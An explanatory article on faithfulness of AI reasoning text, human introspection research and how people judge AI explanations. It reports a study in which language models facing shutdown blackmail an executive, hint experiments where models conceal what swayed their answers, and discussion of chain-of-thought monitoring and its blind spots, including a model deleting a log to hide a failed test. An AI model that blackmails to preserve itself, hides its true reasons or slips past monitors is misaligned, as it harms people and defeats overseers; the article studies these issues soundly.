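Here p(a) is the share of continuations that end in answer a when a different sentence replaces S, and q(a) is the share when S stays. The sum runs over all the answers. The importance is zero if S makes no difference. If the model splits evenly between two answers without S, but gives the first 90 per cent of the time with S, the importance is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51.

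The study covered 20 reasoning texts on ten difficult mathematics problems, averaging 144 sentences each. One problem asks how many binary digits are needed for 66666 in base 16. The model was initially on course to answer 20, counting four binary digits for each of the five digits. But the first 6 becomes 110 rather than 0110, so the correct answer is 19. In the thirteenth sentence, the model set out to convert the number to decimal first, and from there the share of continuations that reached the correct answer rose steeply. An older method, which interrupts the model and makes it answer immediately, did not reveal this sentence's importance because the model had not yet done the conversion.

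Sentences that set out a plan, expressed doubt or backtracked tended to have more effect than sentences that carried out a calculation. Once the plan was set, the calculation would usually follow anyway. This makes the answer to the James question look less absurd, because "Let me break this down step by step" contributes no numbers but does introduce a method. A reader who looks for the source of the numbers will miss that influence.

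Bogdan and colleagues also have a version for pairs of sentences, which comes close to what the participants had to judge:

effect of S on T = P(T appears later, given S) − P(T appears later, given a different sentence in place of S)

If a sentence with the meaning of T appears in 80 per cent of continuations with S and 30 per cent of those without it, the effect is 0.5. This measure gives the size of an influence instead of a yes or no. It also counts T wherever it appears, so the effect doesn't increase if S only makes the model write T sooner than it would have anyway. A reading test based on this measure would be fairer to the readers but would take far more computing.

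There still might not be a single correct answer key. Bogdan and colleagues also tried leaving a sentence in the text but blocking the model from using it when writing later ones. They compared the effects with those from resampling using a rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means unrelated orders. The average was 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. They consider this substantial, since the methods capture somewhat different things and resampling is noisy. But a participant who could identify causes perfectly by one method would get many questions wrong if the key came from the other. Some of the 71 per cent of answers marked wrong in the human test may be wrong only by the standard of sentence deletion.

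Resampling has its own weakness, because a model can write a removed idea again later. In the blackmail scenario, Macar and colleagues therefore kept resampling until the idea no longer reappeared, and then measured the effect on the outcome. The assistant in this scenario learns that it is about to be shut down and that the executive in charge is having an affair. One model wrote, "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations," which most readers would take to be the motive.

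Sentences of this type were the easiest to remove, taking about one to four attempts, and removing them barely changed whether the model resorted to blackmail. Their effect was between 0.001 and 0.003 on the importance scale above, while sentences that planned the blackmail mattered more. Macar and colleagues call this a null finding and do not claim that it settles whether anything like self-preservation was at work inside the models. It does suggest that the sentence that sounds most like a motive can have very little to do with what the model does. No people judged these texts, but the result comes from a better measure than deletion and supports the general conclusion of Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg.

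### Is the answer in the text at all?

Readers may fail to find the important sentence because they read badly or because the text doesn't contain enough information to identify it. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) give some evidence for the second explanation. They used language models as the readers and trained some of them for the task.

Their measure of a step's importance comes from reinforcement learning, a way of training programs by rewarding good results:

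advantage of a step = P(same final answer, after the step) − P(same final answer, before the step)

They estimated each probability by letting the model continue 50 times. In one geometry problem, the model wrote that it might have misread the problem set-up, and later that it might have put point A in the wrong place. Both sentences look like ordinary checking. The first did not change the probability of reaching the final answer, but the second raised it from about 52 to 94 per cent because it led the model to a sign error in the position of a single point.

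Du and colleagues counted a step as consequential if they were confident that it had moved the probability by more than 10 points. Only about 2 per cent of steps in the texts used for the main comparison qualified. The judges ranked steps by importance and were scored on how close to the top they placed the consequential ones. A random ranking would score about 0.02. The highest realistic score was roughly 0.6, rather than 1, because the researchers could only estimate which steps were consequential.

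The best judge without special training scored about a ninth of that maximum. Training helped a lot with texts that ended in a wrong answer, where scores reached 0.28 to 0.30. On texts that ended in a correct answer, the trained judges scored only 0.065 to 0.10. The higher scores may be partly due to an easy clue, since models often introduced a wrong answer in the last step.

If a judge trained on examples cannot find the decisive step in a correct solution, an untrained person has little chance of finding it. Larger trained judges did hardly better than small ones, which also suggests that the words of a solution contain little of the information needed to find that step. This evidence concerns effects on the final answer, which is not what Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg asked about, but it is still a reason not to blame their participants.

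Using school arithmetic also has a drawback. The researchers wanted problems that would not distract people from looking for causes. But in tests by Du and colleagues, easy problems such as those in GSM8K produced fewer texts with any consequential step, because the model was likely to reach its answer whatever it wrote along the way. For hard competition problems, nearly every text had at least one. With those problems, researchers could ask people about steps that mattered more, but the participants would have to understand the mathematics.

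A step can be necessary and still have a low advantage. When a capable model evaluates a logical expression, it may have to work out one part before it can finish, and it may do so correctly every time. That step then has an advantage of zero, because the model was certain to include it or something equivalent. A person who calls the step essential is right about the logic of the solution.

### The dispute over reasoning text

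*State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up to the human test, offers an account of how reasoning text can help a model without explaining its answer. Its analogy is a person who is solving a problem on a whiteboard and whose memory is wiped every ten seconds. In each interval, the person can read the board and add one word. The words let the person continue, but they leave out most of the thinking, and some may be abbreviations that only the writer understands.

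A language model works under a similar restriction. Only the tokens carry over from one round of calculation to the next, because the model can recompute everything else from them. Levy and colleagues illustrate this with a program that writes the sequence 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42, calculating each number from those before it. The sequence does not reveal the formula. The program could even add 10 to every number it writes and subtract 10 whenever it reads one back. It would then write 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52 and work just as well, but a reader who took those numbers literally would be wrong about every one.

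This proves only that words and function can come apart. It does not show how often they do in real models, and models that learned from human writing have some reason to use words in the human way. The people who reject reasoning text as an explanation therefore rely mainly on experiments. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, argue that it can be misleading, and that it is neither necessary nor sufficient for a trustworthy interpretation of a model. ("Chain of thought" is the usual name for reasoning text.)

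The best-known experiments use hints. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with hints that pointed to wrong answers. According to *Reasoning for No Reason*, a summary of their work, the hints swayed the models, but the models frequently left them out of their reasoning text. Someone reading that text would see an argument for an answer and not know that the hint had influenced it.

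Models differ a good deal in how often they mention such cues. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that models trained to reason at length do so significantly more often than other models. In *Lie to Me* (2026), a language model judged whether reasoning models' text was faithful when a hint had influenced their answers. The average share judged faithful ranged from 39.8 to 74.6 per cent across models, with DeepSeek-R1 at 66.6. The share also varied with the type of hint, averaging only 34.2 per cent across models when the hint put pressure on a model to be consistent. These rates are too low for a reader to assume that a cue had no influence because the text does not mention it.

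It is less clear whether the omission makes the whole text unfaithful. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) reply to the critics that a reasoning text can be faithful without mentioning the hint. An experiment by Macar and colleagues gives this some support. They took 40 texts in which a model had followed a hint without mentioning it. They then gave the model the same questions without the hint and had it continue from the first part of each text.

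As Macar and colleagues transplanted more of the text, the model gave the hinted answer more often, and the increase was usually gradual. So the hint had affected many small choices in the reasoning, such as which facts the model recalled and whether it reconsidered. The word "Wait" appeared 30 per cent less often when there was a hint. They call this "nudged reasoning". On this view, the text is part of how the model reached its answer, but the critics are still right that it conceals why the reasoning favoured one answer.

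Du and colleagues found a different pattern in a small model that judged people's behaviour in everyday disputes. Without a hint, 58 per cent of its reasoning texts contained at least one consequential step. When the prompt suggested an answer, 15 per cent did, and the model agreed with the suggestion 95 per cent of the time. In most of those cases the answer was settled before the reasoning began. The two results come from different models and tasks, and they suggest that reasoning text does not always play the same role when a hint is present.

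Reasoning text affects ordinary users whether or not it shows how the model reached its answer. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) simulated a situation in which people could not check the answer themselves. Reasoning text made them more willing to accept the model's answers, whether right or wrong. Users who can check the steps are better off, because they can use the text as a worked solution. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) studies that use and sets aside whether the text reveals how the model reasoned. Finding an arithmetic mistake in the text is useful even if the mistake did not cause the wrong answer.

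Monitoring may be another use of reasoning text that the criticism doesn't rule out. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue for reading a model's reasoning text to catch an intention to misbehave. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) summarises their argument as being that current models reason in ordinary language and need the text for sufficiently hard tasks. The whiteboard comparison helps explain this need, because a calculation too long for one interval has to leave something on the board.

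Monitoring a model requires less information from its written reasoning than explaining its decisions does. If a model writes that it will delete a log file so that nobody notices a failed test, a monitor can raise an alarm without knowing which earlier sentence led to the plan. A person who scored 29 per cent on the test by Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg could do the same, so their result is a weak argument against monitoring. The hint experiments are a stronger argument, because a monitor can't react to something that the model leaves out. If a hidden influence only slightly shifts many separate choices, there may be no single sentence that should raise an alarm.

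Fyshe concludes in *Unreliable narrators* that nobody should use reasoning text to ensure safety. That is a sound objection to relying on the text alone, but a monitor that misses some cases can still be useful, provided that people don't take the absence of a warning as proof that nothing is wrong. Even supporters of monitoring call the opportunity fragile, since new training methods could make the text less readable, and new designs could let models do more of their reasoning without words.

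## Why people give confident reasons for processes they cannot observe

Saenko worries about human judges because people know so little about themselves. She told Boston University that if somebody asked why she had put on a particular shirt that morning, she could come up with a rationalization, but she does not know what her brain really did. The article's writer goes further, saying that people do not understand how they make their own decisions and so have little hope of working out how a network with millions of neurons makes one.

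Psychologists have often tested the claim that people give confident reasons for processes they cannot observe, and their results support a narrower version of it. Extending the claim from people to neural networks requires a separate argument.

### Reasons for choosing between identical stockings

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a study presented to passers-by as a consumer survey. The researchers laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked 52 people which pair was the best quality, and why. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the interviewer asked directly whether position could have affected their choice, almost everyone said no.

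Nisbett and Wilson point out that knit, sheerness and weave seem like good reasons for liking a pair of stockings, while its position on the table does not. Because the pairs were identical, any answer that cited a difference in quality was wrong about the stockings. The answer may still have matched the shopper's experience, since the last pair may have felt smoother to her.

*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) defends introspection by arguing that sceptics have confused the process of deciding with its causes, and that only the process is a proper target for introspection. A shopper could then correctly report that she had compared four pairs and liked the last one best, without knowing why she liked it best. This may be enough to defend introspection, but her answer still doesn't explain why she chose that pair, because she did not know what made the difference.

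In another experiment, Nisbett and Wilson had 81 students memorise pairs of words, including some meant to prompt a particular answer later. A student who had learned "ocean-moon", for example, might be more likely to name Tide as a detergent. On average, the pairs raised the share of such answers from 10 to 20 per cent. Nearly all the students could remember nearly all the pairs, yet they almost never mentioned one as a reason. They said Tide was the best-known detergent, or their mothers used it.

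Once the researchers suggested the idea, about a third of the students agreed that the words had probably affected them. To check whether this was real awareness, Nisbett and Wilson calculated a ratio for each prompted answer:

awareness ratio = students who reported an influence / students whom the words influenced

The researchers estimated how many students had been influenced by subtracting the number who gave the answer without learning the pair from the number who gave it after learning the pair. The number of students who claimed an influence ranged from 0 to 244 per cent of that estimate. For some answers nobody noticed a real influence, and for at least one, more than twice as many students claimed an influence as had probably experienced it.

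People also report being influenced by things that made no difference. Nisbett and Wilson asked 152 students to read an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. They removed a description of the baby's messy crib from some copies. Of the students who had read the description, 86 per cent said it had increased the extract's emotional impact. The average ratings of that impact with and without the description differed by less than 0.1 on a seven-point scale.

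Nisbett and Wilson chose these situations largely because they expected people to be wrong, so the studies can't show how often people misjudge themselves in ordinary life. But the researchers' own guesses were no better than the participants'. Most of the things they expected to influence people had no effect, and they discovered the effect of position by accident, after failing to influence shoppers with the smell of the clothes.

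### The same reasons from people who were not there

Nisbett and Wilson propose that people explain their actions by judging what would plausibly have caused them, rather than by looking back at what happened in their minds. These judgments rely on general ideas that people mostly share with those around them. If this is right, an outsider who has only heard about the situation should give much the same answers.

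Nisbett and Bellows tested this by having women read a long file about someone applying for a job as a counsellor. They varied five details: whether the applicant was physically attractive, had superb academic credentials, had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk or had been in a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. Because only some readers received each detail, the researchers could measure its true effect by subtracting the average rating without it from the average rating with it. The readers then said how much each detail had affected their judgements. A separate group, who had not read any file, said how much such details would affect them.

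| Judgement of the applicant | Correlation of readers' reports with true effects | Correlation of readers' reports with observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy towards clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| How much they liked her | −0.31 | 0.89 |

For intelligence, the observers' guesses correlated 0.98 with the true effects, so they were as accurate as the readers' reports. Most people know what makes someone seem intelligent. For the other three judgements, the common beliefs were apparently wrong, and readers and observers made the same mistakes. Nisbett and Wilson therefore propose that a correct report should not count as self-knowledge unless it is more accurate than an outsider's guess.

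That is a good standard, but the evidence in the table is weaker than it looks because each correlation compares averages for only five details. The 95 per cent interval around the 0.14 correlation for sympathy runs from about −0.85 to 0.91, so the readers' reports on sympathy could have been anything from badly wrong to very accurate. The agreement between readers and observers is more convincing because it is high in all four rows. Critics later reanalysed the study and concluded that the readers did have some access to their own mental processes.

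### Reasons for a choice that nobody made

The stockings study shows that position influenced the group's choices, but not which shoppers it influenced, since some would have picked the pair on the right by chance. *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) used a card trick to catch individuals giving reasons that could not be right.

In one experiment, 120 people looked at 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and chose the more attractive face in each pair. For three of the pairs, the experimenter secretly swapped the photographs, so people explained their choice while looking at the face they had rejected.

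Two people saw through the trick because the experimenter performed it badly. The other 118 went through 354 swaps and noticed 46 of them (13 per cent) at the time. Even counting the swaps they identified in an interview afterwards, they noticed no more than 26 per cent. They were no better at noticing when the two faces looked less alike. Johansson and colleagues call this failure to notice "choice blindness". They also described a similar experiment to the people who had noticed nothing, and 84 per cent of them believed they would have spotted such a swap.

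Some of the explanations were plainly invented. One man who had chosen a blonde woman, for example, said he liked her dark hair. Others still referred to the original choice, such as praise for a smile when the woman shown after the swap was not smiling. Many could have been about almost any face. Raters who did not know which explanations followed a swap scored them all for emotion, detail and certainty, and found no difference between the two sets.

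Johansson and colleagues say that, on a radical reading, this similarity casts suspicion on ordinary explanations too. But similar wording does not show that both sets were equally false. People who received the face they had chosen may have remembered their real reasons, while the others may have forgotten which face they chose and honestly described what they liked about the one in front of them. Still, nobody could tell the true explanations from the invented ones by how confident or detailed they were. This matters for any experiment that has nothing else to check people's explanations against.

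The same group later had people taste jams and smell teas, then secretly switched the contents of the containers before asking for reasons. *Magic at the Marketplace* (Hall et al., 2010) reports that people detected no more than a third of the switches. Even when the switch was between cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit jam, they detected no more than half. These choices hardly matter to anyone, and people may keep better track of decisions they care about. Johansson and colleagues have no doubt that most of their participants would have spotted the swapped faces if they had been looking for them.

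### Knowing how a zipper works

People overestimate how well they understand simple machines, as well as themselves. In 2002, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil called this the "illusion of explanatory depth". *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their method. Participants first learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They then rated how well they understood 48 items, such as a zipper and a can opener. For four of the items, they wrote a step-by-step explanation of how the item works, tried to answer a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. Finally, they rated their understanding again.

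People rated their understanding lower after trying to explain how something worked. They overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of film plots, facts such as national capitals, or procedures such as cooking pasta, so the effect was more than a general habit of overrating oneself. *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees* (Körner, Schütz and Petersen, 2024) found the illusion again for devices in three preregistered studies with a total of 607 people.

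Researchers still disagree about why ratings fall. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts produce the result. Someone who asks how a Bluetooth speaker works usually wants to know how to connect a phone to it, not to hear about radio waves. On this account, the first rating is partly an accurate judgment of how well the person can operate the device. Meyers et al. (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, report that explaining an unrelated phenomenon also exposes the illusion. So people may lower a rating without having found a gap in their knowledge of that device.

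Trying to explain how a zipper works tends to correct people's overconfidence, because they soon reach a part whose movement they can't account for. I doubt that trying to explain a neural network would do so as reliably. An explanation such as "It saw ears and a tail, so it said dog" sounds complete because it describes what a dog-recogniser is for, and most people don't know enough about the network's calculations to notice that the explanation leaves them out.

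### When people can report their own thinking

In *Verbal Reports as Data*, Ericsson and Simon (1980) accept that people gave inaccurate reports in experiments like Nisbett and Wilson's, but they attribute the inaccuracy to the questions people were asked. In their model, people can report what they are paying attention to because it is in short-term memory. If a researcher asks about something a person never attended to, the person has to infer an answer, which may sound like a memory.

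Suppose someone multiplies 17 by 6 in her head and says "60, 42, 102" as she goes. Her report is good evidence of how she reached the answer because it gives the intermediate results she is using. If a researcher waits until she has done 50 such sums and then asks how she usually multiplies, she may describe the method she learned at school. Ericsson and Simon say the researcher should ask about particular sums to recover what she remembers of her thinking. Researchers rarely do this. After a long series, people remember little about individual trials, and practice makes some steps automatic, which leaves less to report. Many researchers also want a general description, not details of each trial.

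They also explain how to check a report. If people say they solved a problem by setting smaller goals, the claim is weak evidence, because they could say it without remembering anything. If they immediately name particular goals that fit the problem and the other evidence of how they solved it, their answer is much harder to explain unless they remember the steps.

The two sides are closer than they first appear, because Nisbett and Wilson grant that people have a great deal of private knowledge and that their studies do not show that people could never report a process accurately. They suggest that people might do better if a researcher told them to watch their own thinking and interrupted them while it was happening. If Saenko noticed that only one shirt was clean, she can probably give the correct reason for wearing it. But she can't report the influence of something she never noticed,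 and asking her for a reason may simply produce a plausible guess.

### From one's own mind to a network

The argument that runs from this psychology to neural networks has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People explain their own choices from general ideas about what is reasonable.
2. They use the same ideas to explain what a network does.
3. A network may rely on cues that those ideas leave out.
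4. So people's explanations of a network can be coherent and false.

The experiments support the claim about people's own choices, but only for influences that people did not notice or would not think plausible.

There is much less evidence that people treat neural networks the same way. The observers in the job-applicant study applied common ideas to a situation they had only heard about, but they were explaining human judgements. The experiments on stockings, faces and zippers support this premise only by analogy, because none of them asked anyone to explain an AI system. Saenko's kitchen example does involve a network, but it is a thought experiment.

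Two of the studies already described tested people on real networks. In the 2018 experiment, workers rated traces and predicted failures, but nobody asked them why the network had given its answer. The 2025 test by Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg comes closer to that question, because readers had to pick the sentence that had caused another. They often agreed on a plausible sentence that was wrong by the deletion test. This would be expected if they were imagining how a person would reason, but the researchers did not test whether they were. Other researchers have measured biases in how people rate AI explanations, which is direct evidence about the explanations people approve of, but not about those they would come up with themselves.

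The premise about unexpected cues is the safest of the three. Researchers have planted telltale words in training examples and confirmed that the trained networks used them. Taylor and Taylor (2020) explain in *Artificial cognition* that a network's weights reflect what was true in its training data, which may not be true in the world. The cue can also be one that influences people, such as position on a table, which influenced shoppers even though none of them named it.

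How well people understand their own minds does not determine how well they can explain a neural network. Someone who understood her own mind perfectly would still be wrong about a network if she assumed that it recognised dogs the way she does. Someone who has no idea why he chose his shirt may still be able to explain why a car won't start. The important question is whether people assume that the network decides as they would, and studies of self-knowledge can't answer it.

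### Running the same decision twice

In one important respect, a neural network is easier to understand than a person's own mind. The Boston University article's version of the argument also depends on the opposite assumption, that if people can't understand even their own minds, they have no hope of understanding a network.

To find out whether position influenced a particular shopper, a researcher would have to return her to the moment before she chose and rearrange the stockings. Neither the researcher nor the shopper can do this. But anyone with a copy of the kitchen network can cover the cupboards in the photograph and run the network again with the same weights, so any difference in the output must come from that change.

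Peter Norvig, a director of research at Google, said in 2017 that when people are asked how they made a decision, they generate an explanation afterwards, and it may not be the true one (quoted in Taylor and Taylor). He expected the same problem if engineers trained one system to explain another's decisions. But he pointed out that because engineers have access to the system being explained, they can change its input slightly and see whether the output changes.

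Psychologists can discover the causes of people's decisions even when those people cannot explain them through introspection. Taylor and Taylor point out that psychologists have studied mental processes through experiments since at least 1868, when Donders used response times to identify stages of perceiving and responding. They have also built models of memory and attention without observing either directly. Nisbett and Wilson compared choices across a group of shoppers and learned something about them that the shoppers did not know.

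Observers of a network face practical limits. Companies keep many of their systems secret, so outsiders see only the inputs and outputs. Lillicrap and Kording argued that even a full copy of a network does not come with an explanation. A researcher who tests one change at a time also has to decide what to change, so human expectations can still influence the results. Nisbett and Wilson set out to test smell, and found the effect of position only because it happened to show up in their results. A program can reduce this problem by covering every part of a photograph in turn, whether or not anyone expects that part to matter.

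In the same article, Saenko says that it should be possible to teach people how machines make predictions. Nisbett and Wilson's account gives this some support. They expected car mechanics to describe fairly accurately how they tell ignition trouble from carburettor trouble, because mechanics learn explicit rules and keep finding out whether they have applied them correctly. People who study a network might improve in a similar way, but only with the right feedback. If they learned only whether the network's answers were correct, they might become good at predicting its mistakes and still be wrong about its reasons. To correct their ideas about the reasons, they would have to say which part of a photograph mattered and then see whether the network's answer changed when somebody covered that part.

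## What human ratings measure, and what training on them produces

People who rate an explanation usually cannot see the network's calculation, so they compare the explanation with what they already believe about the task. Herman (2017), in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, argued that if researchers choose methods by such ratings, the methods may come to fit people's beliefs better but describe the network less accurately. The paper contains no experiment, but later studies measured some of the predicted effects.

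### Describing a network and persuading a user

Herman distinguishes two strategies for producing explanations. A descriptive strategy produces the explanation that matches the network as closely as the format allows. If the format is a decision tree with at most ten levels, the descriptive explanation is the tree within that limit that best reproduces the network's outputs. Under a persuasive strategy, the explanation matches the network less closely so that it can better suit the user's preferences, knowledge or expectations.

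Persuasion in this sense need not be dishonest. Herman counts simplification as persuasive, so cutting a tree from 40 levels to 10 to help a person follow it would be persuasion. But when the user has a wrong idea of how the network decides, past a certain point an explanation earns higher ratings by resembling that idea, even if it becomes more complicated or less faithful.

One of Herman's proposals makes the trade visible by writing the user's beliefs into the formula that the explanation has to minimise. For a single input, with the usual squared error as the measure of how well the explanation matches the network, this gives

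error = (network − explanation)² + C × (user − explanation)²

Here C runs from 0 to 1 and stands for how far the user trusts his or her own judgement over the explanation. The error is smallest when

explanation = (network + C × user) / (1 + C)

Suppose a network gives a borrower a 0.9 chance of repaying a loan, the user expects 0.3, and C is 0.5. The best explanation under this formula would imply a chance of 0.7, which misstates the network's output but is easier for the user to accept. Herman wanted researchers to set C openly so that they could control this tradeoff between accuracy and acceptability. Researchers who choose methods by ratings may be making a similar tradeoff without knowing how large C is.

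Herman also expected the problem to grow. Journals tend to publish the methods with the best scores, and later researchers copy those methods, perhaps without anyone noticing that some of the scores came from flattering the user.

Some evidence suggests that people judge a system by how sensible its explanations look. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) found that participants underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made less sense to a person, whatever accuracy they had actually observed. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, cite an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which participants trusted a biased model almost ten times more when they saw misleading explanations than when they saw truthful ones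 that revealed the bias. Choosing the explanations that produced the most trust would have meant choosing the misleading ones.

### Believing wrong predictions

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2022) tested how convincing people find explanations of correct and incorrect predictions, in 19 studies of 50 people each, covering four explanation methods. GradCAM and BagNet produce saliency maps. ProtoPNet and ProtoTree match parts of a photograph to small patches from the training pictures, so a bird's wing might appear beside a similar wing.

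In the agreement task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and said how confident they were that the prediction was correct. Most of the photographs showed birds from 200 species, which few people can tell apart. The researchers also hid the names of the predicted species, so participants couldn't answer from what they knew about birds.

| Photographs and method | Correct predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed | Difference in points |
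|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, GradCAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 5.2 |
| Birds, BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 18.0 |
| Birds, ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 19.6 |
| Birds, ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 3.2 |
| Everyday objects, GradCAM | 70.8% | 55.2% | 15.6 |
| Everyday objects, BagNet | 66.0% | 64.4% | 1.6 |

On average, people believed about 60 per cent of the wrong predictions. Kim and colleagues call this confirmation bias, but I don't think the study isolates that. The names were hidden, so participants had no opinion about the bird for the explanation to confirm. They may have expected computers to be right or tended to say yes when unsure, and either would produce the same numbers.

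A group that saw the photographs without explanations would have helped by showing how often people say "correct" when they have no relevant information. If that figure were 60 per cent, the explanations would not have made people more credulous. The researchers left this group out because, without names or explanations, it would have had no basis for judging the predictions. That is a good reason if the aim is only to see whether people can tell right predictions from wrong ones.

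Given the variation between participants, the share of wrong predictions they believed is, in three of the six rows, too close to half to rule out chance. The share differs clearly from half for GradCAM and ProtoTree on birds and for BagNet on everyday objects.

The researchers' main test, the distinction task, avoids participants' tendency to say yes. Participants saw four possible predictions for one photograph, each with its own explanation, and were asked to pick the correct one. With GradCAM on birds, they were right 71.2 per cent of the time when the network was right, but only 26.4 per cent when it was wrong, about the 25 per cent expected from guessing. The task measures whether explanations help people catch errors, so a low score does not show that the maps were unfaithful. If the network predicted the wrong species, a faithful map for that species might well look more convincing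 than the map for the right one.

*HIVE* found almost no correlation between participants' confidence and how well a GradCAM map fell on the object in the photograph, which complicates the idea that people simply prefer maps that mark the object. Hiding the class names may have contributed, since people who don't know what the network predicted have less reason to expect the map to mark a particular thing.

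Participants still wanted explanations, even though these had given them limited help in spotting mistakes. They said they would switch to a model without explanations only if it was more accurate, by an average of 6.2 per cent for low-risk uses such as identifying birds and 10.9 per cent for high-risk uses such as self-driving cars.

*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that HIVE is unfair to the two methods that match patches, because participants must give fine-grained ratings of vague qualities, on which opinions differ widely, and are not shown the weight the models give each match. The objection is reasonable, but it does not affect the results for GradCAM and BagNet.

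### Explanations with little or nothing in them

Researchers can give some people an empty explanation to separate the effect of an explanation's content from the effect of having one at all. The idea comes from a 1978 experiment by Ellen Langer and colleagues at a library photocopier. A researcher asked to go ahead of the person waiting. When the researcher had only a few pages, 60 per cent of people agreed to a bare request and 94 per cent agreed when the researcher claimed to be in a rush. But 93 per cent also agreed when the researcher gave the uninformative reason "because I have to make copies".

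Eiband, Buschek and colleagues tried this with a mock-up of an app that recommends meals in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (2019). Thirty people planned a diet for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. Ten saw no explanations. Ten saw empty ones; for example, the app asked for the mother's age and weight "because the algorithm takes them into account". The other ten read that the app would use those details to calculate a minimum calorie intake and other figures.

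Two of the ten people who got no explanation agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations. Nine of the ten with empty explanations agreed, as did all ten with real ones. The app recommended a salad for lunch. Nobody without an explanation chose it, compared with four people in each of the other groups.

The difference in reported trust is large enough to be hard to dismiss, even with ten people per group. The difference in salads is weaker evidence, because a gap of four to none between two groups of ten would occur about 9 per cent of the time even if explanations had no effect.

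The supposedly empty explanation also gave people a reason to choose the salad. It promised that the user would "reach the best result" with the recommended meal, and the participants' instructions said that the mother would rather avoid salad as long as this did not affect the result too much. The four people who chose the salad after seeing this explanation said they wanted the best result for her. The study therefore does not isolate the placebo effect, a response to the mere presence of an explanation. A better version would show the promise to all three groups.

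Eiband and colleagues conclude that later experiments should compare a real explanation with an empty one as well as with none, because otherwise researchers cannot attribute the effect to the explanation's content. For example, *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) reports that people trusted a system more when it gave explanations, whether as rules, pictures or language. The reason may be something these formats share, such as the fact that they are all explanations.

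*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) reports that Shymanski and colleagues (2025) found users were as satisfied with empty explanations as with ones they could act on. It also cites a study by Spillner and colleagues (2026) in which the trust people reported did not match how much they relied on a system.

Lukassen and colleagues studied explanations written by language models. The models turned a forecast of a household's weekly electricity use, and scores for the factors that had influenced it, into a short text. Such texts had earned ratings between 4.0 and 4.8 out of 5 for qualities such as plausibility and coherence. The researchers then tested whether the texts helped readers with five tasks, the first of which was to estimate how far off each forecast was. Readers were right 41.7 per cent of the time when they had the scores and the forecasting program's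 error statistics, and 39.2 per cent of the time when they also had the text.

The readers in these experiments were language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, which had also written the texts. They stood in for people who are not experts, but the results can't show how such people would react. The results are also less certain than they appear in the summary. The 95 per cent interval for the text's effect on the odds of a correct answer runs from roughly halving them to raising them by nearly half. The researchers report that the texts made the readers more confident and that an empty text had much the same effect, but in this first task the rise in confidence was too small to rule out chance. The most worrying finding was that, in a task with unusual inputs, the texts made the readers worse at noticing that a forecast was unreliable.

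*Why Would You Suggest That?* (2024) found that people tended to trust a language model's response whatever type of explanation came with it, but false explanations reduced their trust when they ranked several responses side by side. Most users of AI systems see one explanation at a time, so they have nothing to compare it with.

### Scrambled charts

Experts may be as easy to satisfy as other people. *Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020) studied data scientists, who build machine-learning models for a living. The models in the study used 1994 US census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. They were not neural networks, but the charts explaining them resembled those that people use to explain neural networks. One tool drew a separate curve for the effect of each feature, such as age. The other, SHAP, gave each feature a score for its contribution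 to a prediction.

The researchers first watched 11 data scientists use the tools on data that contained deliberate faults. For example, they had replaced the real age with 38 for a tenth of the people with high incomes, which created a spike in the chart at that age. Four of the 11 noticed something odd. One participant wrote of the spike, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it", and added that it made sense. On average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems but rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

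In a survey of 197 data scientists, about half saw the ordinary charts, and the rest saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. The two groups gave similar ratings for how reasonable the explanations were and how ready the model was for use. But those who saw the rearranged charts were less confident that the model itself was reasonable, so the charts' content did make a difference.

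People could make up explanations for both ordinary and scrambled charts. One participant with an ordinary chart decided that widowed people earn more because they inherit assets. Another, with a scrambled chart, listed a person's education, job, marriage and race, and concluded that a high income made sense. As with the swapped photographs of faces, a fluent reason did not show that the person had noticed what they were looking at. In *Why asking an AI to explain itself can make things worse* (MIT Technology Review, 2020), Kaur said that automation bias, people's readiness to accept what a computer produces, had been a very important factor.

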